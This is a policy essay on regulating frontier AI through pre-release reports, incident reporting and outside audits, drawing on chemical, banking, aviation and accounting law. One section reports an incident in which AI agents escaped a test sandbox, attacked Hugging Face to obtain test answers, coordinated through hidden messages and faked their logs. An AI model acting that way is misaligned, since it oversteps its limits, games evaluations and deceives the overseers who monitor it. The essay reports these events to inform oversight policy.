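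The Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020 that was supposed to improve the dossiers. It postponed the revision several times, and its own scrutiny board rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). The Commission will instead amend the technical annexes, an approach that Weizman criticized for excluding the Parliament (*Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*, 2026). The amendments could still require more data on low-tonnage chemicals, but changes to the registration procedure itself appear to be ruled out.

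Besides the weak dossiers, many substances have no registration at all: one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked one in recent inspections across 29 countries, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026).

### The American alternative

REACH made companies file dossiers for chemicals that were already on sale, though many of the dossiers are poor. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without any new safety data. To order a test, the EPA generally had to write a formal regulation and show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without the test, or that large amounts reached people or the environment.

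Over three decades, the EPA required tests on about 200 of these chemicals and restricted five chemicals or chemical groups. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most asbestos products. A federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not proved that it had chosen the least burdensome way to reduce the risk.

New chemicals received a little more scrutiny. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it began manufacturing one, but it did not have to run any tests first and could go ahead if the agency did nothing.

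Congress reformed the act in 2016. The EPA must now judge the risk of each new chemical before a company can manufacture it. The agency can order tests without writing a regulation, and it must evaluate existing chemicals by set deadlines, in order of priority. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement, and in 2024 the EPA banned the last kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. But an existing chemical can stay on sale while its evaluation is pending, and the law still doesn't require a standard set of data for every chemical.

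Exempting existing products avoids an enormous backlog. *Chemical Reaction*, a 2008 article on the American response to REACH, reported that 30,000 chemicals would need data. The EU instead spread the work out by phasing in registration until 2018. This produced what *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances* called the largest collection of chemical toxicity data in history, and gave regulators dossiers they can check, even if some are flawed.

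### Filing a report on an AI model

The American AI laws treat older models much as the 1976 act treated older chemicals. They require transparency reports only for new or substantially modified models, so a developer never has to report on an older model it leaves unchanged. The EU's AI Act instead gives providers of older models until August 2027 to comply.

California doesn't require any official to read the report before a release, even for a new model. If the report needed approval, the model would stay off the market until an agency approved it. REACH registration is somewhere in between. ECHA can block a sale if data are missing, but it doesn't judge their quality until later, if ever.

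Under the EU Code of Practice, developers send the AI Office a model report before a model goes on the market. The report has to justify the developer's conclusion that the risks are acceptable, state the safety margin, and describe conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. It also documents the tests and safeguards and includes any reports from outside evaluators. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later.

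The AI Office cannot keep a model off the market just by rejecting an inadequate report, because neither the Code nor the AI Act requires the Office to accept the report before release. Nor does the Office issue anything like ECHA's registration number. It can ask for more information, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers are stronger than ECHA's over a weak dossier, but the Commission would have to use them after customers had started to rely on the model.

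| Rule | What the company does before sale | Whether officials can block the sale at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publishes a report, by release at the latest | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Sends a model report to the AI Office | No, but the Commission can act later |
| REACH registration | Files a dossier and passes a completeness check | Yes, if data are missing |
| US law on new chemicals since 2016 | Notifies the EPA and waits for its decision | Yes |

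### Who should have to prove what

The best argument for making developers prove that a model is safe enough comes from the American experience with chemicals. A regulator that needs evidence of danger before it can demand safety data may never be able to demand it. Developers have the model, the computing power and the staff to test it, and they can usually do so before anyone else has access. The burden of proof also determines whether developers benefit from delay. A developer that must satisfy an agency before release loses money each week its evidence is late, but if the agency must prove danger after release, the developer can earn money while they argue.

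REACH gives companies the first incentive only until they have a registration number. After that, a company with a poor dossier benefits from a slow compliance check. An AI law that copied REACH would therefore need officials to examine the most important evidence before release, when they have the most influence over the developer.

That review would cause delays, which matter more for AI than for most chemicals. A solvent may stay on the market for decades, so a wait of a few months makes little difference, but a leading AI model may be out of date within a year. ECHA had three months just to confirm that dossiers from the last rush before the first deadline were complete. An agency that took as long over each AI model could hold back useful products, including improved safeguards, and its staff would be under pressure to approve whatever was submitted. A short fixed deadline would help,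 provided that missing it did not count as approval. Before 2016, a missed deadline did count as approval for new chemicals in the United States.

The unsettled science of AI testing is a harder problem. Toxicologists have internationally agreed methods for testing whether a chemical causes mutations. Even so, the German reviewers could not decide whether 31% of the entries for mid-volume chemicals were adequate, mostly because companies had used arguments or substitute data instead of the standard test. Nearly all the evidence that an AI model is safe also consists of arguments or substitute data. If the law demanded proof that a model couldn't help anyone build a weapon, no developer could provide it, and officials would have to either block every model or accept an argument they could not properly assess.

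A more workable rule would specify what a developer has to prove, for example that it ran certain tests with a stated amount of effort, that outsiders tried to get past the safeguards, and that the results stayed below a level set in advance. Officials could reject an incomplete report without having to decide whether the model was safe. A human reader checking for completeness would still miss some bad evidence, but the check would at least stop the release of a model whose developer had not done the required testing.

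A condition of sale also doesn't cover a model that its developer never sells. REACH avoids this problem by requiring registration for manufacturing as well as sale, so a company generally has to register a substance it makes for its own use. California's proposed AB 1 would likewise require developers to assess a frontier model before using it internally. REACH has lighter rules for chemicals that stay inside a closed process, and a company that notifies ECHA can make a substance for research and development for five years without registering it. Copying the research exemption for AI would leave much of developers' internal use uncovered, since AI research is one of the main uses of their internal models.

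## Reporting incidents and evidence of danger

The American AI laws rely on developers to tell the state when something goes wrong. They don't require a review before release, and such a review couldn't show what a model will do months later. In SB 53's opening findings, which AGORA reproduces, California's legislators wrote that timely incident reports would help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if threatening new capabilities emerged. But developers must report a much narrower range of events than that aim suggests.

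### What counts as an incident

The law calls a reportable event a critical safety incident. Counsel Stack, a legal database, carries the definition, which covers four situations:

- Stolen or altered weights: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
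- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The catastrophic harm clause has the highest threshold. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

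Only SB 53's deception clause applies before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model and stored them for later use, the developer would not have to report the theft under the law, because nobody had died or been injured. Nor would it have to report a model that escaped the company's network and ran on rented servers, unless the model deceived the developer in the process.

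According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, amendments limited some types of incident to those that actually cause harm. The law's whistleblower provisions define incidents slightly more broadly. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a theft of a model's weights also counts if it leads to property damage, even if the model isn't above the computing threshold. An employee could therefore have legal protection for revealing a theft that the company has no duty to report.

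### How long developers have

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the reporting rules on Counsel Stack. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of an incident but sets a 72-hour deadline, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

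The EU Code of Practice sets its deadlines by the type of harm.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time for the first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| Illinois | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
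| EU Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | 5 days |
| EU Code, death | Same | 10 days |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days |

The event that starts the reporting period can matter as much as the period's length. A Californian developer could argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until it finishes its own investigation, which might take months. New York and Illinois leave less room for that argument, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the period.

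The first report can be short. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public.

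### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the models to an isolated environment. The models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might store the answers to the test.

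The attack involved hundreds of agents, which are copies of a model working on their own with software tools. Investigators from two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents left each other secret messages on a board, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

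According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected it, shut it down and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. The intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to the company's statement, cited in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. By then someone had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

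On 10 August a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

This conclusion is easy to follow for three of the four clauses. OpenAI had lost control of its models, and they had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, one of the behaviours the law lists. But nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

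The deception clause is harder to dismiss. It excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. If agents faked their logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the clause would still apply only if that demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law does not quantify. Snow also gave his answer before METR and Redwood published their report in late August. The office could reach a different conclusion on the fuller evidence, but under SB 53 the developer first has to decide whether its own model's behaviour was alarming enough to report.

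State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, concluded that the veto had been a mistake. He told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the attack. The bill's text supports him, because it did not require anyone to have been harmed. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defines an incident as an event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrably raise the risk of a catastrophe, though that would have been a difficult case to make when 700 agents had broken into another company. In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but unfinished.

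OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Monitoring would fix a basic weakness, because a reporting deadline that starts at discovery has little effect if the developer isn't looking for incidents. But OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would exclude attacks on the developer's own systems, even though the attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

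The public knows about the July attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to announce it. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar cases, and SB 53 did not cover those either.

There may be many more incidents. The attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the complaint contrasts this with 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly. If both figures are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the cases. Some of the 80 may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it wasn't supposed to reach. Outsiders can't tell, and the attorney general alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

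### Where to set the trigger

A law with a high reporting threshold, such as SB 53, does not capture near misses, but a low threshold can overwhelm officials with reports of trivial incidents.

New York considered a lower reporting threshold. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the first version of the RAISE Act covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including unrequested autonomous behaviour, unauthorized access to weights and critical failures of the developer's controls. The amended act uses California's definition instead.

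The number of reports a lower trigger would produce depends on its wording. Suppose twelve developers each lost control of their agents 80 times a year and reported every case. Officials would receive 960 reports a year, or about four each working day, which a small team could read. Now suppose the trigger were any action that nobody had requested. If a developer's agents perform a million tasks a day and do something unrequested in one task out of 1,000, that developer alone would file 365,000 reports a year. Nearly all would concern minor matters, such as a file saved in the wrong folder.

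American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. A bank can pay a large fine for failing to report a launderer, but it seldom suffers for reporting an innocent customer.

Takáts (2011), an economist, modelled the result in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. The bank knows more than the government about its customers, but it can't be sure who is a criminal. For each transfer, it compares the cost of filing a report with the fine it expects to pay if it stays silent. In a simplified version, the bank files when:

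chance of laundering × fine > cost of filing

If filing a report costs a bank $200 and the fine for failing to report a criminal transfer is $20,000, the bank reports any transfer with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the government raises the fine to $2 million, the bank reports any transfer with more than a 0.01% chance.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 very suspicious transfers, of which 20% are criminal, and 100,000 slightly odd ones, of which 0.1% are criminal. The police have time to investigate 100 reports, and all reports look alike to them.

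| Fine | Reports filed | Launderers among them | Launderers the police can expect to find in 100 investigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| $2 million | 101,000 | 300 | 0.3 |

With the higher fine, the bank reports 100 more launderers, but all 300 become much harder to find. Takáts's remedies, lowering the fine or charging the bank a fee for each report, follow from the inequality. He noted that American fines and filings rose in the years he studied, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. That fits the model but doesn't prove it, because investigators turned to terrorism after 2001 and may have had less time for other cases.

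American financial institutions filed about 1.3 million suspicious activity reports in 2008 and 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Among those that kept track, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4% of its reports. That figure understates how useful the reports are, since investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. But FinCEN itself has tried to discourage defensive paperwork, and in October 2025 it told banks that they don't have to document every decision not to file.

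AI regulators are in little danger of receiving too many reports at the moment. There are few frontier developers, and while a bank can file a report for $200, an AI company's engineers might need several days to prepare one. The danger would grow if a state combined a vague reporting trigger with very large fines for failing to report, because developers would then be safest reporting everything. Officials would also need some way to sort the reports. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

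A law may handle this trade-off better by listing the specific events that must be reported. British employers must report injuries at work and also certain "dangerous occurrences" that hurt nobody, such as the collapse of a crane. The employer doesn't have to judge how likely a death was. An AI law could similarly list events such as a model reaching a network it had no permission to use, a model altering its own logs, or an outsider obtaining model weights. Each is serious enough to justify an official's time, and an engineer can usually establish whether it happened. The list would need regular updates, since models may cause trouble in ways it doesn't cover.

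### Evidence of danger before any incident

A developer may learn that its model is dangerous from a test in which nothing went wrong, for example if the model gives a tester sound advice on making a virus more contagious. SB 53 does not treat that result as an incident, so the developer does not have to file an incident report. The result might still appear in a transparency report if the company releases the model, or in a confidential quarterly summary.

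Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA now interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. The company must report even if the risk is unproven and nobody has become ill.

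The best-known violation concerns PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont that PFOA appeared to cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to the chemical and tested the blood of workers who had been pregnant. It found PFOA in a baby's umbilical cord blood, which meant that the chemical could pass from mother to child. Two of seven babies born to exposed workers had defects of the eyes or face. Seven births were too few to prove that PFOA was the cause, but they were a strong reason to look further. In 1984 the company found PFOA in tap water from communities around the plant.

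DuPont did not give the EPA its blood results. The agency learned of them in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the company's files through a lawsuit for a local farmer whose cattle had died. The EPA brought a case in 2004, and DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a penalty of $10.25 million, the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had obtained until then, and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. A panel of scientists later studied people who had drunk the water, and by 2012 it had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

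DuPont argued that it had never had a duty to report, because the presence of a chemical in blood is not evidence of harm and later work had failed to confirm the eye defects in rats. The second point was scientifically fair, but section 8(e) exists so that the regulator can weigh such evidence while it is still uncertain. If the EPA had received the 1981 results, it could have ordered further studies about twenty years earlier. Instead, the company that profited from the chemical decided whether the evidence was serious enough to report.

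The case suggests that an AI version of the rule should rely as little as possible on the developer's opinion of the risk. A law could require a report within 30 days whenever a model passes a capability threshold in the developer's own safety framework, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI would then have had to notify the state when it decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" in cybersecurity. As Kolt and colleagues warned, such a duty may deter testing, and a company could also set its thresholds too high for its models to reach. Section 8(e) has the same weakness, but REACH offers a way to limit it, by requiring companies to carry out the studies as well as disclose the findings.

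### Getting companies to report near misses

Companies have little reason to report a near miss voluntarily, since doing so embarrasses them and may attract an investigation. Aviation regulators dealt with this problem after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

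In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and had NASA run it. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. NASA has no power to punish the people who report. The FAA also waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days, unless the case involves a crime or accident or the person has another recent violation. People now file roughly 100,000 reports a year.

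The volume of reports shows that confidentiality and limited immunity can lead people to report their own errors. It is a poor measure of how often errors happen, because filing is voluntary. Confidentiality would also be harder to protect in AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but if only a few companies train frontier models, a reader could often guess which one had the accident. It would be easier to copy the separation between the agency that receives reports and the one that enforces the rules. Developers might be franker with an agency that can't fine them.

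Limited immunity has worked for companies as well as individuals. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical firms reduced, capped penalties if they searched their files for studies they should have submitted under section 8(e). More than 100 companies took part and handed over more than 10,000 documents. This revealed how widely firms had ignored the rule and brought in far more evidence than the EPA could have obtained by suing them one at a time. Such an offer works best when companies don't expect another, since otherwise they can wait for the next one. For AI, immunity could cover the incident itself but not any attempt to hide it, and not a second incident caused by a fault the developer had promised to fix.

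Even with confidentiality and immunity, if Cal OES receives no incident reports, it can't tell whether developers had no incidents, failed to notice them or decided not to report them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Health officials who track polio use zero reporting, which requires clinics to send in a form every week even if they saw no suspected cases. A missing form prompts a phone call. A frontier developer could likewise state every quarter that it had looked for reportable incidents and found none, and briefly describe how it looked. Somebody at the company would then have to check. SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban doesn't cover a developer that says nothing, but one that falsely reported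 no incidents would risk violating it.

A developer might sincerely report "none" and be wrong, as OpenAI presumably would have been if it had reported while its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The statement's reliability therefore depends on how well the developer monitors its systems.

Early reports also tend to be incomplete. OpenAI's first account of the July attack came weeks before outsiders described the message board and the faked logs. All three states allow, but do not require, a developer to amend its first report when it learns more. The EU Code requires signatories to send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. American nuclear plants similarly notify the regulator of an urgent event within hours, then send a written report within 60 days that explains the cause and what they will do to prevent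 a repeat. A short first deadline is more reasonable when a fuller report comes later, because the first report only has to alert the regulator.

### What California has to report back

Near-miss reports prevent accidents only if other companies learn from them. NASA helps flight crews learn from each other's mistakes by publishing a searchable database of its aviation reports and a monthly newsletter that prints some of them in the pilots' own words.

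California's version is much less detailed. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few developers, officials may have to remove most of the detail to keep a company anonymous, including the technical detail that would help another developer avoid the same failure. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Agencies in both states must also recommend any changes they think the law needs, which could include broadening the definition of an incident.

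Cal OES also has a poor record of completing the reviews it must write after disasters. The state auditor found in 2019 that it had completed eight reviews for 65 emergencies declared between 2014 and 2018, according to LAist. The agency's first AI report will not include the attack on Hugging Face if Cal OES keeps to its reading of the law.

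## Audits by outside parties

If a developer told California that it had found no critical safety incidents, state officials would have nothing to check the statement against. An outside auditor could read the company's logs, interview its engineers and look for unreported incidents. Illinois is the only American state that requires audits of frontier developers, and they don't begin until 2028. According to the law firm Akerman, neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

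### What an audit can test

A developer might promise in its framework that before each release, outside experts will spend 100 hours trying to get past the model's safeguards against biological weapons. An auditor can examine that promise at four levels of detail.

| Question | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the document exist? | Finds the framework on the company's website and ticks off the required topics | The company may ignore it |
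| Did the company follow it? | Compares the experts' timesheets with the release date of each model | The company may have kept its promise only because one careful employee remembered it |
| Do the controls work? | Tries to push a dummy model through the release system without a signed test report | 100 hours may be far too few |
| Is the plan adequate? | Judges whether 100 hours of attacks is good evidence that the safeguards hold | Nobody may know enough to say |

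Anyone with a web browser can do the check in the top row. Checking whether the company kept its promise requires confidential records, which only describe the past. A test of controls also gives some reason to expect the company to keep its promise next time. Judging the plan itself requires an opinion about how dangerous the model is and how much risk is acceptable, so two competent auditors could disagree.

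*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is good enough.

### The Illinois audit duty

The Illinois Act passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

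The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but a lucrative consulting contract might not. A developer may keep the same auditor for as many years as it likes, or replace one that has written a critical report.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. A ban on notes could cause problems, because accounting standards call for working papers detailed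 enough for another auditor to retrace the work.

The Act limits the audit to compliance with its section on frameworks, although some law firms describe the audit as covering the whole Act. The frameworks section also contains the rules on transparency reports, summaries of internal use and false statements. Incident reporting has its own section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported its incidents to the state. The auditor will still get a partial view of incidents, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to them.

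The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe the audit's methods. The Act doesn't define substantial compliance. Most people would say that a developer that ran 49 of 50 promised tests had substantially complied, but not if the missing test was the one for biological weapons on its most capable model.

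Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies anyway, since the Act exempts any they hold from freedom of information requests.

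A bad report would give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit, because breaking the framework is itself a violation, but it doesn't stop the developer from releasing models or oblige it to accept the auditor's recommendations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists skipping the audit among the violations that carry civil penalties. According to Wilson Sonsini, developers may comply with a federal rule instead of the Illinois one only if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits.

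The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The framework and audit requirements start on the same day, so an auditor hired immediately would have almost no record of compliance with Illinois law to examine. However, the largest developers will have had two years of practice under California's law.

### How New York dropped its audit clause

New York considered audits before Illinois did. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in March 2025. The bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and given the attorney general the right to read the unredacted report. That May, a coalition opposed to the bill argued in a letter, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, that the audits would be a barrier to entry for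 new developers.

The New York State Senate later printed an amended bill, 6953-B, without the audit clause. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) confirms that senators passed this version. The bill texts therefore show that legislators removed the clause before passage, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York passed an audit requirement and then lost it in months of negotiation. The act already lacked an audit clause when Governor Hochul rewrote it in December 2025, using California's law as a base (City & State, 2025).

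The same amendment deleted a less conspicuous rule in the original bill, which required developers to write their safety plans in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developers had followed them. An auditor needs that detail as much as access to the company's files. The NYU centre quotes one developer's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", which does not commit the company to consulting anyone.

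Gounardes tried again in May 2026 with a bill that fixes several weaknesses of the Illinois version. As printed by the New York State Senate, it would have the auditor check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and its public statements matched the findings, and identify where the framework was too vague to assess. The auditor would publish the summary, and officials could inspect the full report. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor. The bill had not left committee by late July, according to FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026). A bill with the same title appeared in the New York State Assembly at that time.

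### How finance came to audit controls

Enron had an auditor when it collapsed, and American companies had by then published audited accounts for almost 70 years. In 2000, the auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services, and refusing to approve Enron's books would have put both fees at risk. The total was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who handled the account.

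No independent body checked the auditors. The big accounting firms reviewed each other, and Deloitte approved Andersen's quality controls in a review announced a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and required the partner in charge of each audit to rotate off after five years. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting. It also expanded the audit at larger companies, where the auditor must give a separate opinion on those controls.

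Suppose a company requires two signatures on every payment above $10,000. The auditor follows one payment from invoice to bank statement to understand the procedure, then checks a sample of payments for both signatures. If the control fails in a way that could reasonably let a significant error into the accounts, the company has a "material weakness", and even one requires the auditor to report that the controls are ineffective. About one in six companies failed in the first year, and the share fell as companies fixed the problems. This test is much stricter than "substantially complied", under which many successes might outweigh one serious failure.

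The early audits were expensive, partly because the first standard led auditors to test almost everything. In 2007 regulators replaced it with a shorter one and told auditors to concentrate on the largest risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, then found in a survey that the average yearly cost of complying with section 404 had fallen from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million.

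Researchers disagree about whether the benefits to small companies justified the cost. Iliev compared companies near the size threshold and found that compliance lowered small firms' market value on balance. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, studied small companies exempt from the auditor's opinion requirement. They estimated that these companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They compared this saving with $719 million in lower earnings at companies that did not fix weak controls, and $935 million in market value losses that were delayed because companies had not disclosed their problems.

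The difference may partly reflect timing, since Iliev studied the expensive early years. The later estimate depends on a statistical model of which companies were hiding weaknesses, so it is less certain than the fee savings. Still, it suggests that some managers who assess their own controls miss or conceal faults that an auditor would have found.

### Checking the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also replaced the accounting firms' system of reviewing each other with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for most of its work. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They select some of each firm's audits and read the working papers.

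In its 2023 inspections, the board found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits it reviewed, meaning that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The rate fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Inspectors pick difficult audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But the four largest firms have a century of experience, detailed standards and regular inspections, and they still failed to gather enough evidence in a fifth of the audits reviewed. A new profession auditing AI developers without inspections is unlikely to do better.

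Inspection seems to improve auditors' work. Some foreign governments barred the board's inspectors from their territory. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of American-listed companies whom the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors who could expect an inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more often warned that a client might not survive. Countries that bar inspectors may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with auditors taking more care when someone might read their files.

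Auditors also try to game inspections. KPMG hired staff from the board, and some of them passed on confidential lists of audits that inspectors were about to examine. KPMG employees then reviewed those files again. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. Some American cities similarly used advance knowledge of air monitoring days to have cleaner air on those days.

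### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and barred plants from using the same one for more than three years in a row, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

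Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for a reformed audit and left the other 240 under the usual system. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
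- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

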